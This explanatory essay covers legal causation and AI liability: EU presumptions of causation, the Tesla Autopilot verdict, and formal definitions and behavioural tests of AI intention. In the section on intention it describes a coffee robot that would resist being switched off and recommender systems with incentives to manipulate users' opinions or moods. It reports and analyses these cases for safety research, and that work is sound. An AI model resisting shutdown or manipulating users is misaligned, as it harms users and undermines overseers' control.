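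If the action never protects anyone from the injury, the first row of the table is correct and the probability is exactly 50%. But this assumption isn't enough to determine the probability if the injury would have happened later anyway, because according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also count something as a cause if it made the injury happen sooner.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, show why this matters for compensation. They imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with the 18 cases that doctors would expect without the radiation. Two biological models fit these figures:

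- The radiation causes mutations that give six soldiers leukaemia and has no effect on the others. It harmed 6 of the 24 patients, or 25%.
- The radiation brings leukaemia forward by five years in everyone who was going to get it. Six of the patients would otherwise have stayed healthy until after the 20 years, and the other 18 would have become ill later within that period. It harmed all 24.

Most formulas for the probability of causation use only the six extra cases among the 24 patients, which gives 25%. Greenland and Robins call this the excess fraction. A court that wants to know how many patients the radiation harmed needs the etiologic fraction, their term for the share of cases in which radiation played any part. They argue that nobody can estimate this share from epidemiological data without strong biological assumptions, however many people are studied. A law that compensates only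 claimants whose probability of causation is above 50% would pay either all 24 patients or none of them, depending on the biological model.

Schachtman Law's *Contra Parascandola’s Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk* replies that claimants usually have no evidence for the more complicated model. This is a good reason to reject a claim if the claimant has the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that the simpler model is true.

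Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the average number of healthy years that exposed people lose, which can be estimated with a good comparison group. But the average doesn't show how many years a particular patient lost. Even an estimate of the average loss among patients who fell ill at a certain age depends on the biological model.

### What courts and compensation schemes do instead

Many compensation schemes use the formula despite these problems. For example, *The work-relatedness at a case of acute lymphoblastic leukemia* describes the assessment of a cancer doctor who had worked with radiation and developed leukaemia. The assessors estimated the doctor's radiation dose, converted it into an excess relative risk (ERR, the relative risk minus 1) and calculated

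probability of causation = ERR/(1+ERR)

Radiation counted as a cause if the formula gave a result above 50%. The formula is equivalent to 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, so it gives the lowest probability of causation compatible with the risk figures. A claimant whose result falls short of 50% may therefore still have a strong case.

Other schemes presume causation. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, a 2026 paper on AI accountability, cites the American vaccine scheme, which pays compensation from a tax on every dose and uses rebuttable presumptions to guide decisions about causation. Claimants whose injuries meet the scheme's criteria don't have to show that they would have stayed healthy without the vaccine.

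A scheme can also pay in proportion to the probability of causation. The British nuclear industry's Compensation Scheme for Radiation-Linked Diseases makes partial payments to workers if that probability is estimated at between 20% and 50%. In the United States, Senator Orrin Hatch proposed in 1984 to pay every exposed patient the full compensation multiplied by the attributable fraction. Greenland and Robins object that this doesn't remove the ambiguity, since each soldier with leukaemia would receive either a quarter of the full amount or all of it, depending on which fraction the scheme used.

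Courts that recognise "loss of chance" treat the lost chance of a better outcome as the injury. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 20% to 40%, and a patient dies after a doctor negligently fails to give it. The probability that the treatment would have saved this patient is between 25% and 50%, depending on the causal model, so the family can't win under the usual standard, which requires more than 50%. Under loss of chance, they could receive 20% of the full damages, because the patient lost 20 percentage points of survival. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award of 37.5% of the full damages because a doctor had failed to diagnose stomach cancer when the patient still had a 37.5% chance of survival.

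This approach replaces the counterfactual with a difference in survival rates, which a clinical trial can measure, but not every court accepts it. Schachtman Law describes *Samaan v. St. Joseph Hospital* (2012), in which a federal appeals court found that evidence about the benefits of a clot-dissolving drug did not meet the "more likely than not" standard.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

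The European Union is about to introduce presumptions of causation that cover AI. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not careless, and defines software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

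Under Article 10, the claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But the same article includes presumptions that make this easier:

- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically fits the defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.
- If proof is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both.
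- If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court must presume that the product is defective.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to Mondaq, courts will decide case by case what counts as excessive difficulty, and the use of machine learning is one factor they may consider.

Suppose a defect in an AI system raises the risk of an injury from 10% to 15%, compared with the same system without the defect. As before, the probability of causation is between 33% and 100%. If the patient has to prove causation, the trial data are not enough, because the probability could be below 50%. If the court presumes causation, the manufacturer has to show that the patient would probably have been injured anyway, and the data are not enough for that either, because the probability could be above 50%. The presumption shifts the burden of proof, so the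 patient loses in the first case and wins in the second on the same evidence, although neither result establishes whether the defect caused the injury.

The disclosure rule is different because it can produce new evidence. For instance, a manufacturer's logs might show that its system ignored a patient's allergy, but they would not show whether the patient would have recovered without treatment.

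The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive therefore doesn't cover money lost by an AI agent such as JPMorgan's, so the customer bears the loss.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria is late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had consulted on a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

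### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes the directive's "presumption of causality", which required the claimant to prove that the defendant broke a relevant law, that it was reasonably likely that the defendant's negligence influenced the AI system's output, and that this output led to the damage.

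Because of the last condition, the presumption would have helped claimants only with the link between the defendant's negligence and the output. A patient would still have had to show that a different output would have prevented the injury, and trial data often can't establish that.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The withdrawal became official that October. In 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members argued that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

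### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

American courts have no presumption like the EU's, but a jury recently ruled on a crash involving a partly automated car. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend. Before the trial, Tesla told Fortune (2025) that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and that a distracted driver had caused it.

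The two explanations are compatible. If McGee had watched the road, he might have stopped in time, and a better-designed system might have prevented the crash despite his inattention. *The Probability of Causation* warns against speaking of "the cause" because an outcome can have several but-for causes, and their probabilities can add up to more than 100%.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The 33% is Tesla's share of the responsibility, not the probability that Autopilot made a difference. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July, the attorneys general of three states asked an appeals court to overturn it or reduce the punitive damages, arguing that such large awards discourage useful innovation.

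Under the EU directive, McGee's behaviour would not reduce what a manufacturer owed the two victims for a defect. Article 13 allows a reduction for the injured person's own fault, but not for the actions of a third party.

### Should the company bear the burden?

The main argument for presumptions is that companies know far more about their systems than the people they injure. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes that courts presume a defect whenever an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that American courts already have a similar doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, under which they presume negligence when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence.

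Presumptions also encourage companies to collect better evidence. A manufacturer, unlike an injured patient, could run trials that record more about each patient, which can narrow the range of possible harm. This argument is weaker when no feasible trial or record would settle the question.

The main cost is that companies may pay for injuries they didn't cause. In the example where a defect raises the risk from 10% to 15%, the three approaches lead to very different payments for every 100 patients:

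| Rule | Injured patients who receive compensation | Total paid, in full awards |
|---|---|---|
| The patient must prove causation | 0 | 0 |
| The company must disprove causation | 15 | 15 |
| Each injured patient receives one-third | 15 | 5 |

The defect adds five injuries per 100 patients in every causal model that fits the trial, so only proportional payments make the company pay for the net increase in injuries. But these payments can be unfair to individuals. If the defect never prevents an injury and never merely hastens one, five patients receive a third of what they lost, and ten are paid for injuries they would have suffered anyway.

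Proportional liability therefore seems better when nobody could have obtained the missing evidence, and a presumption seems better when the company could have obtained it but didn't. The EU directive applies its presumptions in both situations, but a claimant must establish a defect before relying on the typical-damage presumption. This gives some protection to a company whose system chooses treatment 2 and raises recovery from 50% to 80%, because a death after treatment doesn't by itself make the system defective.

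In the European Parliament's debate, the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison works well for injuries that rarely happen without a defect. If a defect raises the risk of injury from 0.1% to 5%, it caused at least 98% of the injuries that follow, and a court hardly needs to presume causation. Causation is harder to establish for medical AI because many patients would have become worse without it.

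## Does what an agent intends depend on the model?

Liability usually depends on what a defendant caused, but blame also depends on what the defendant was trying to do. AI researchers have proposed definitions of intention that don't assume machines have minds. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it acts to bring the effect about, and would have no need to act if the effect were certain anyway. Testing this requires a counterfactual, and two causal models that predict the same results for every experiment can imply different answers about what the agent intended.

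### Intending to influence a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention alongside the measure of blameworthiness described earlier. Suppose an agent takes action a, and O is one or more variables. Write U_{a',S_a} for the utility of taking another action a' while a set of variables S keeps the values it would have had under a. The agent intends to influence O if some set S that contains O meets two conditions:

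- For at least one alternative a', E[U_a] ≤ E[U_{a',S_a}]. In other words, once a's effects on S are certain, some alternative is at least as good as a.
- No smaller part of S would be enough.

In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 6, so the fire gains him 4. If he were going to get the payment anyway, he would leave the garage alone and gain 10, so he intends to get the payment. If only the destruction of the car were certain, leaving the garage alone would gain him nothing, and he would still start the fire. He would also leave the garage alone if both the payment and the destruction of the car were certain, but the payment alone is enough for that, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

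The definition allows S to be larger than O because people can have several reasons for one action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and that each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would have no reason to plant it only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

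Whether an agent intends an effect depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both effects. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way. Choosing the alternatives is much like choosing a default action for measuring harm.

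What an agent intends can also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which lead to a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would get the job without studying, so the grades alone would remove her reason to study. The definition therefore implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her. The accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set of outcomes that would remove her reason to study if guaranteed, so she intends to get the job, even though both models predict the same results for every experiment on studying, grades and jobs.

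### Intending to cause an outcome

Ward and colleagues make the definition more precise. They consider policies, which are rules that pick an action for each situation the agent might observe, and they ask in which cases the agent intends an outcome. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of O in a case with background factors e if there is an alternative policy π', a set of variables S containing O, and a set of cases for each variable in S, such that:

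- π' would be at least as good as π if each variable in S, in its own set of cases, had the value it has under π.
- The cases for O include e.
- Neither S nor any of the sets of cases could be smaller.

Suppose an algorithm earns a reward whenever a user watches a video, so it shows addictive content to keep the user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app open, which also counts as watching. Making sure that a sleeping user "watches" changes nothing, so the minimality condition excludes those cases. The algorithm intentionally causes watching only in the cases where its recommendations make a difference.

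Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separately define the outcome an agent intends as the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that this can lead to the opposite verdict. If the best result for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep, then under this definition it intends the user to watch only in that case, and it can't influence whether the user falls asleep.

The definition also covers intermediate goals. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. If the beans were certain to be there, a policy that skipped getting them would be at least as good, so the robot intends to get the beans. By the same reasoning it intends to resist being switched off, which is why the definition interests safety researchers. This reasoning requires the alternative policies to include ones that skip a single step. If the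 only alternative were to do nothing, guaranteed beans would still not produce coffee, so getting the beans would not count as intended on its own.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. The proof relies on the minimality condition. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some case, fixing the outcome in that case would change nothing, so a minimal set would not include the case.

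From this they conclude that an agent never intends an outcome that would have been the same whatever it did. That conclusion seems too strong, because it overlooks preemption. Suppose an AI system prescribes a mild drug and the patient recovers. Without the prescription, a doctor would have given a harsh drug that works equally well. Let recovery be worth 1 and let the harsh drug cost 2:

| What is certain if the system prescribes nothing | Utility |
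|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 |
| The patient recovers | −1 |
| The doctor doesn't give the harsh drug | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

Prescribing the mild drug is worth 1, so the system loses its reason to prescribe it only in the last row. By the definition, the system intends both the recovery and the absence of the harsh drug, although the patient would have recovered anyway. The theorem still holds, because the mild drug caused the recovery under Halpern's definition. If we hold fixed that the doctor did nothing, the patient would have stayed ill without the mild drug.

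### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a related idea that concerns what an agent has reason to control, whichever policy it actually chose. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision d for which

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

On the left, the agent follows its optimal policy, but X takes the value it would have had under d. Both averages are conditional on the agent's observations. If Bob started the fire but the insurance company behaved as if he hadn't, he would be worse off, so he has an incentive to control the payment. He has no such incentive for the car, because his utility doesn't depend on it.

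Their main example is a system that recommends posts to get clicks. Polarising posts can change a user's opinions and make the user's clicks easier to predict, so the system may have an incentive to influence opinions. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would bring no reward.

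An instrumental control incentive and an intention both require a causal chain from the decision through a variable to the agent's utility, but they use opposite counterfactuals. The counterfactual for intention changes the action and keeps the variable at the value it would have had under the chosen action. The counterfactual for an incentive keeps the chosen action and gives the variable the value it would have had under a different action.

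### What experiments can determine

All three definitions use nested counterfactuals, which combine responses to two different actions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who might put a lecture online. Doing so affects test results directly, and also indirectly because fewer students attend in person. The nested counterfactual is how students would do if the lecture were not online but attendance were the same as if it were.

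Two experiments can sometimes answer this. Suppose 60% of students attend when the lecture is online. Suppose also that, without an online lecture, 80% of students pass if the lecturer makes them attend and 50% pass if the lecturer makes them stay away. The answer is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%.

This calculation assumes that whatever makes students attend is unrelated to what makes them pass. If the 40% who would stay at home would all pass either way, 80% would pass in total, although the experiments would give the same results. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) makes the more general point that identifying effects along particular causal paths relies on background factors being independent.

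Even independent background factors are not always enough. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when they are enough. Their example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. All of these except the headaches affect survival directly.

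Suppose a researcher asks how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have had without AZT. The answer depends on whether a patient gets pneumonia with AZT, which affects survival directly, and on whether that patient gets it without AZT, which affects the antibiotics they receive. No experiment can show both outcomes for the same patient. The same question about painkillers doesn't have this problem, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

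Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a *recanting witness*, because it has to take the value it would have with the drug on one path and the value it would have without the drug on another. They prove that experiments can't in general identify an effect that involves one. If there is no recanting witness and the background factors are independent, experiments can identify the effect.

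Their proof uses two models similar to the coin models, but with three equally likely values of the background factor. Both models give the same results in every experiment. But when the chosen paths respond to one action and the rest to another, the probability that the final outcome is 1 is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other. Some restricted classes of model are exceptions, such as those with only linear equations. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) confirms that identifying such effects still generally takes stronger assumptions.

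The problem arises for intention when the agent's action affects a variable that influences both the intended outcome and, by a separate route, the agent's utility. This is probably common when an agent acts repeatedly, because early actions change the state of the world, which affects many later results. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reports that experiments can't identify the effects it studies once they extend beyond a single time step.

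Without a recanting witness, experiments can determine what an agent intends on average, but not always in a single case. Suppose an AI system whose only goal is recovery prescribes treatment 2, the only one in stock, and 80% of patients recover. If each patient would have the same outcome without treatment as with it, withholding treatment would also be worth 0.8. The system therefore intends recovery in every model that fits the trials.

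By Ward and colleagues' definition, however, it intentionally caused a particular patient's recovery only if that patient would have died untreated. Among patients who recover after treatment, this share depends on who is allergic:

| Who is allergic | Share of recoveries that the system intentionally caused |
|---|---|
| Only patients who aren't robust | 37.5% |
| Robust and other patients equally | 50% |
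| Only robust patients | 62.5% |

### The mood example

With a recanting witness, even the general verdict can change. Suppose an app can send a user a message (D=1) or not (D=0). The user's mood L is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. The message adapts to the user's mood when they open it, so its content O matches L. If the app sends no message, O is empty. The app's utility U is 1 if the content matches the mood and 0 otherwise.

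Let e be a fair coin. The two models are the coin models from the start, with mood as the outcome:

- In model 1, L = e, so the message has no effect on mood.
- In model 2, L = e without a message and L = 1−e with one, so the message reverses the mood.

As in the coin example, both moods are equally common with and without a message. The content always matches the mood after a message and never does without one. If an experimenter sets L directly, the models become identical, because they differ only in the equation for L. If the experimenter sets O to 0 or 1, O matches the mood half the time, whatever the app does. The models therefore agree on every intervention.

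Now apply the definition from Ward and colleagues, with not sending as the alternative. Sending is worth 1. To test whether the content alone is the app's reason for sending, suppose that the app doesn't send a message but the content is what it would have been with one:

| Model | Coin | Mood without a message | Mood with a message | Content held fixed | Utility of not sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
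| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In symbols, the content is O_1 = L_1 and the mood is L_0, so

E[U_{0,O_1}] = P(L_0 = L_1)

This probability is 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2. Experiments can't determine it, because they never show both of a user's potential moods. Mood is the recanting witness in model 2, since the mood a user would have with a message determines the content, while the mood they would have without one determines the utility.

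To find what the app intends, we have to check every set of variables that could be its reason:

| Held at its value with a message | Utility of not sending, model 1 | Utility of not sending, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Content | 1 | 0 |
| Mood | 0 | 0 |
| Content and mood | 1 | 1 |

In model 1, the content is enough by itself, so the app intends only the content. In model 2, the content and the mood are enough only together. They form a minimal set, so the app also intends to change the mood.

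The sets of cases are also minimal. In model 1, fixing the content for only one side of the coin would make not sending worth 1/2. In model 2, leaving out one side of the coin for either variable would have the same result. Utility also counts as intended in both models, since an agent that was certain of its utility would have no reason to act. The verdicts are the same under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

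The app probably has no reason to change the mood in model 2. If messages couldn't affect mood, the app would still send one and still get a utility of 1. The definition counts the change as intended because content that matches the new mood is worthless to a user in the old one. The concept of an instrumental control incentive seems to handle this better. If the app sends a message but the mood stays as it would have been without one, the content adapts to that mood and utility is still 1, so the app has no incentive to control mood in either model.

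But a small change to the example makes the incentive depend on the model too. Suppose the content matches the user's mood whether or not the app sends a message, and an advertiser pays the app 0.1 for sending one. The app sends it and gets 1.1. To test for an incentive to control the content, we keep the message but give the content the value it would have had without one. In model 1, the content still matches the mood and utility is still 1.1. In model 2, the content matches the user's old mood but not the new one, and utility falls to 0.1. The app therefore has an incentive to control the content only in model 2.

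Designers who want to prevent manipulation may not need to know which model is true. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes training an agent on a model in which its actions can't affect a delicate part of the world, such as a user's mood. The designers have to estimate how the mood would develop without the agent's influence. If their estimate is wrong, the agent would perform worse, but it would still have no incentive to control the mood.

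### The agent's own model

A natural reply to the mood example is that the definitions should use the agent's own causal model, even if it is false, because what someone intends depends on what they believe. Ward and colleagues call this the standard interpretation when assessing intent. They illustrate it with an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because in his model they were different people.

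On this view, an app that uses model 1 doesn't intend to change anyone's mood, even if its messages do reverse moods. The question becomes whether the app has a determinate model of its own, and it no longer matters that experiments on users can't distinguish between the models.

A planning program might simulate each user with explicit equations that anyone could read. A programmer could implement model 1 by using the same random number for a user's mood with and without a message, or model 2 by reversing the number after a message. Both versions make the same predictions and choices, yet the definition implies that only one of them intends to change people's moods. That seems a poor basis for blaming one system and not the other.

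A system that learns from data may not have one definite model. Both models fit the data equally well and recommend sending the message, so training for accurate predictions or high rewards would not favour either. The system might represent only the probability of each result under each action. There would then be no fact about whether it believes that messages reverse moods, and the definition would not determine what it intends regarding mood.

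The agent's preferences may not help either. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, show that if an agent's preferences over interventions satisfy certain axioms, an observer can construct a causal model, probabilities and utilities that explain them. They also work out when the causal model is unique. In the mood example, the two models give the same expected utility to every intervention that sets variables to fixed values, whatever the agent cares about. Two agents with the same utilities but different models would therefore rank all such interventions identically. (Behavioural tests of intention use other kinds of intervention too.)

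Even when an AI agent has a world model, we may learn little about the model's details from the agent's past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how such an agent will act in new environments. Behavioural data alone can provide no more than these bounds.

Human beliefs about causes are not always coherent either. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports that causal models explain some of the variation in people's beliefs about the effects of interventions but leave a substantial part unexplained. People might still have a clear belief about a particular question, such as whether a message would upset a friend, without a complete causal model.

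An agent can also be unsure which model is right, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give it a probability distribution over models. Suppose the app gives model 2 a probability of p, and sending a message lowers the app's utility by c. Sending is worth 1−c. If the app were certain of the content, not sending would be worth 1−p. The content alone is therefore a sufficient reason to send if p ≤ c, and the app intends to change the mood only if p > c.

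With a penalty of 0.05 for sending the message, an app would intend to change the user's mood if it gave model 2 a 6% probability, but not if it gave it 4%. With no penalty, any probability above zero would be enough. This gives a definite answer, but experiments on users could never correct the probability. It also seems wrong to say that an app intends to change someone's mood when it is 99% sure that its message won't.

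Another option is to look at the designers' reasons. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to how a system is built, so that an outcome is intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. This avoids asking what the system believes, and documents or interviews might provide evidence. But the designers' reasons can differ from the goals that the system acquires in training.

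The reply is convincing for Louis, because his mistaken belief changes what he expects to happen when he hits the pedestrian. It is much weaker when the models differ only in their counterfactuals, since an agent may have no beliefs about those. It seems more reasonable to say that such an agent has or lacks an intention only if this is true under every model that fits its predictions. The app would then intend the content, but it would be wrong to claim either that it intends to change the mood or that it doesn't.

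## Can intentions and beliefs about harm be read from behaviour?

An auditor can rarely inspect an AI system's causal model, and usually has to infer the system's intentions and beliefs from its behaviour. Behaviour can show that an outcome mattered to the system, but it shows much less about what the system believes would have happened otherwise, including whether it believes it is harming anyone.

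### Making the outcome certain

Ward and colleagues turn their definition of intention into a test. An agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is certain whatever the agent does. By this test, Bob intended to get the insurance payment when he burned down his garage, but he didn't intend to destroy Alice's car. The tester doesn't need to know Bob's utility function.

Formally, a function Γ gives the policy that the agent adopts in each version of its environment, so its policy in the actual environment M is π = Γ(M). Let M* be a version of M in which, in a chosen set of cases, the variables in a set S keep the values they would have under π, whatever the agent does. The agent behaviourally intends the outcome of a variable in S if Γ(M*) ≠ π and no smaller set of variables or cases would change its policy.

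Ward and colleagues prove that this matches their original definition, which uses the agent's beliefs and utilities, under two conditions:

- The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility after every intervention.
- It chooses π over an alternative only if π is strictly better.

The proof uses the fact that following π is worth the same in M* as in M, because M* only fixes values that π would have brought about. If an optimal agent switches to another policy in M*, that policy must be at least as good as π there, which is what the original definition requires. Conversely, if some alternative is at least as good in M*, the agent switches, and the second condition covers ties.

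Without these conditions, the test applies to almost anything that adapts. A thermostat stops heating a room that is certain to stay warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents.

### Early tests

Ward and colleagues' first example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its policy. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course when the coin was in front of them, so Ward and colleagues conclude that these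 agents intended to get it. Both kinds of agent collect the coin in the original levels, so their scores there would not have been enough to tell them apart.

Strictly, the tester should also check every larger set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible.

They also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, by adding a sentence to a conversation and seeing whether the reply changed:

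| Conversation | What the user adds or says | GPT-4's reply | Verdict of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Recommends aspirin instead of telling the user to call for help | It intended the user to get emergency help |
| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | "Banana" | Stops hinting | It intended this |
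| The same | "Apple" | Keeps hinting | It didn't intend "apple" |
| The same, but the user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | "Monkey" | Moves on to "banana" | It intended "monkey" as a step |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | Refuses, after translating the text without this sentence | It intended the user to learn how to make the explosive |

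The last verdict looks wrong, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have understood their purpose all along, and the added sentence may have shifted its priority from being helpful to being harmless. In that case, they say, the verdict may be correct.

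A sentence added to a prompt does more than make one outcome certain. This one also named the explosive. A tester could check whether the name mattered by including it without saying that the user knows how to make the explosive. If GPT-4 still refused, the user's knowledge would not explain the refusal. The ambulance example has the same problem, because the added sentence also suggests that someone has already taken the symptoms seriously. These few conversations illustrate a method but aren't evidence about today's models.

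### Fixing outcomes case by case

A tester usually sets the outcome to the same value in every case, whereas the formal definition gives each case the outcome it would have had under the agent's policy. The difference matters when the agent can't be sure of succeeding.

Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon whose patients are unlikely to survive surgery but certain to die without it. Suppose that 20% survive surgery, that survival is worth 1 to the robot and that operating costs it 0.05:

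| What is certain, whatever the robot does | Value of operating | Value of not operating | Does it operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0 | Yes |
| Every patient survives | 0.95 | 1 | No |
| Every patient dies | −0.05 | 0 | No |
| Each patient has the outcome that surgery would have brought | 0.15 | 0.2 | No |

If any change in behaviour counted as evidence of intention, we would conclude from the second row that the robot intends its patients to survive, and from the third row that it intends them to die. But in the third row, it stops operating only because surgery has become pointless. The proof excludes such cases by requiring the value of the original policy to stay the same, which happens only in the last row. Running this test requires knowing which patients would survive surgery. That depends on the patients' background factors, which a tester can control in a simulator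 but not in a hospital.

An ordinary test is enough if the policy would have brought the same outcome in every case, as with Bob's insurance payment.

Case-by-case tests could also distinguish the two models of the messaging app. Suppose a tester gave each user the content that a message would have brought, without the app having to send one. The app would then have nothing to gain from sending a message in model 1, but it would still send one in model 2, where messages reverse the user's mood. However, the tester would have to know in advance what each user's mood would be with a message. If the tester instead shows everyone the same content, the app behaves the same way in both models.

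### World models that fit the same behaviour

Even an AI that always maximises expected utility, and predicts the results of its decisions perfectly, may be using any of many causal models. Bellot and colleagues call an AI *grounded* if its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of each decision in a familiar environment. Their medical example has five equally common types of patient and two treatments, here called drug A and drug B:

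| Type | Blood pressure | Does well on drug A | Does well on drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Normal | No | Yes |
| 3 | Normal | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Normal | No | No |

Drug A works for 40% of patients and drug B for 60%, so the AI prescribes drug B. Now suppose that something raises everyone's blood pressure. Two models that both reproduce the table above give different predictions:

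| The AI's model | Drug A works for | Drug B works for | The AI prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Drug B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Drug A |

The models disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is normally not high. In the first model, raising it makes drug A fail for all three. In the second, raising it makes drug A work and drug B fail for all three. An experiment that raised blood pressure would show which model is true, so this ambiguity is easier to resolve than the one in the coin example. But someone who has watched the AI only under normal conditions can't tell which model it uses.

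Bellot and colleagues work out when an observer can nevertheless rule a decision out, meaning that some other decision is better in every model the AI could have. In the simplest case, the AI knows nothing further about the patient. Let Z=1 mean high blood pressure and Y_a=1 mean that the patient does well on drug a. Raising blood pressure changes nothing for patients who already have it, and the others might all do badly or all do well. The drug's success rate afterwards therefore lies between

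P(Z=1, Y_a=1) and P(Z=1, Y_a=1) + P(Z=0)

This gives 0.2 to 0.8 for drug A and 0.4 to 1 for drug B. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either drug. If 80% of patients had high blood pressure instead of 40%, and responded to the drugs as types 1 and 4 do, the ranges would be 0.4 to 0.6 for drug A and 0.8 to 1 for drug B, so the AI would certainly not prescribe drug A.

Watching the AI in several environments narrows the ranges. But if the AI is told only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, and not how, it could interpret the change in any way. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer then cannot rule anything out.

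The ranges also widen if the AI isn't quite grounded or pursues a slightly different goal. With perfect grounding, drug B could be worse than drug A by at most 0.4 in the AI's model. If the AI's probabilities can be off by 0.1, this maximum rises to an estimated 0.55. If instead the AI uses its own idea of health, which might miss one in ten of the patients who do well, the maximum rises to 0.64.

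### Beliefs about harm

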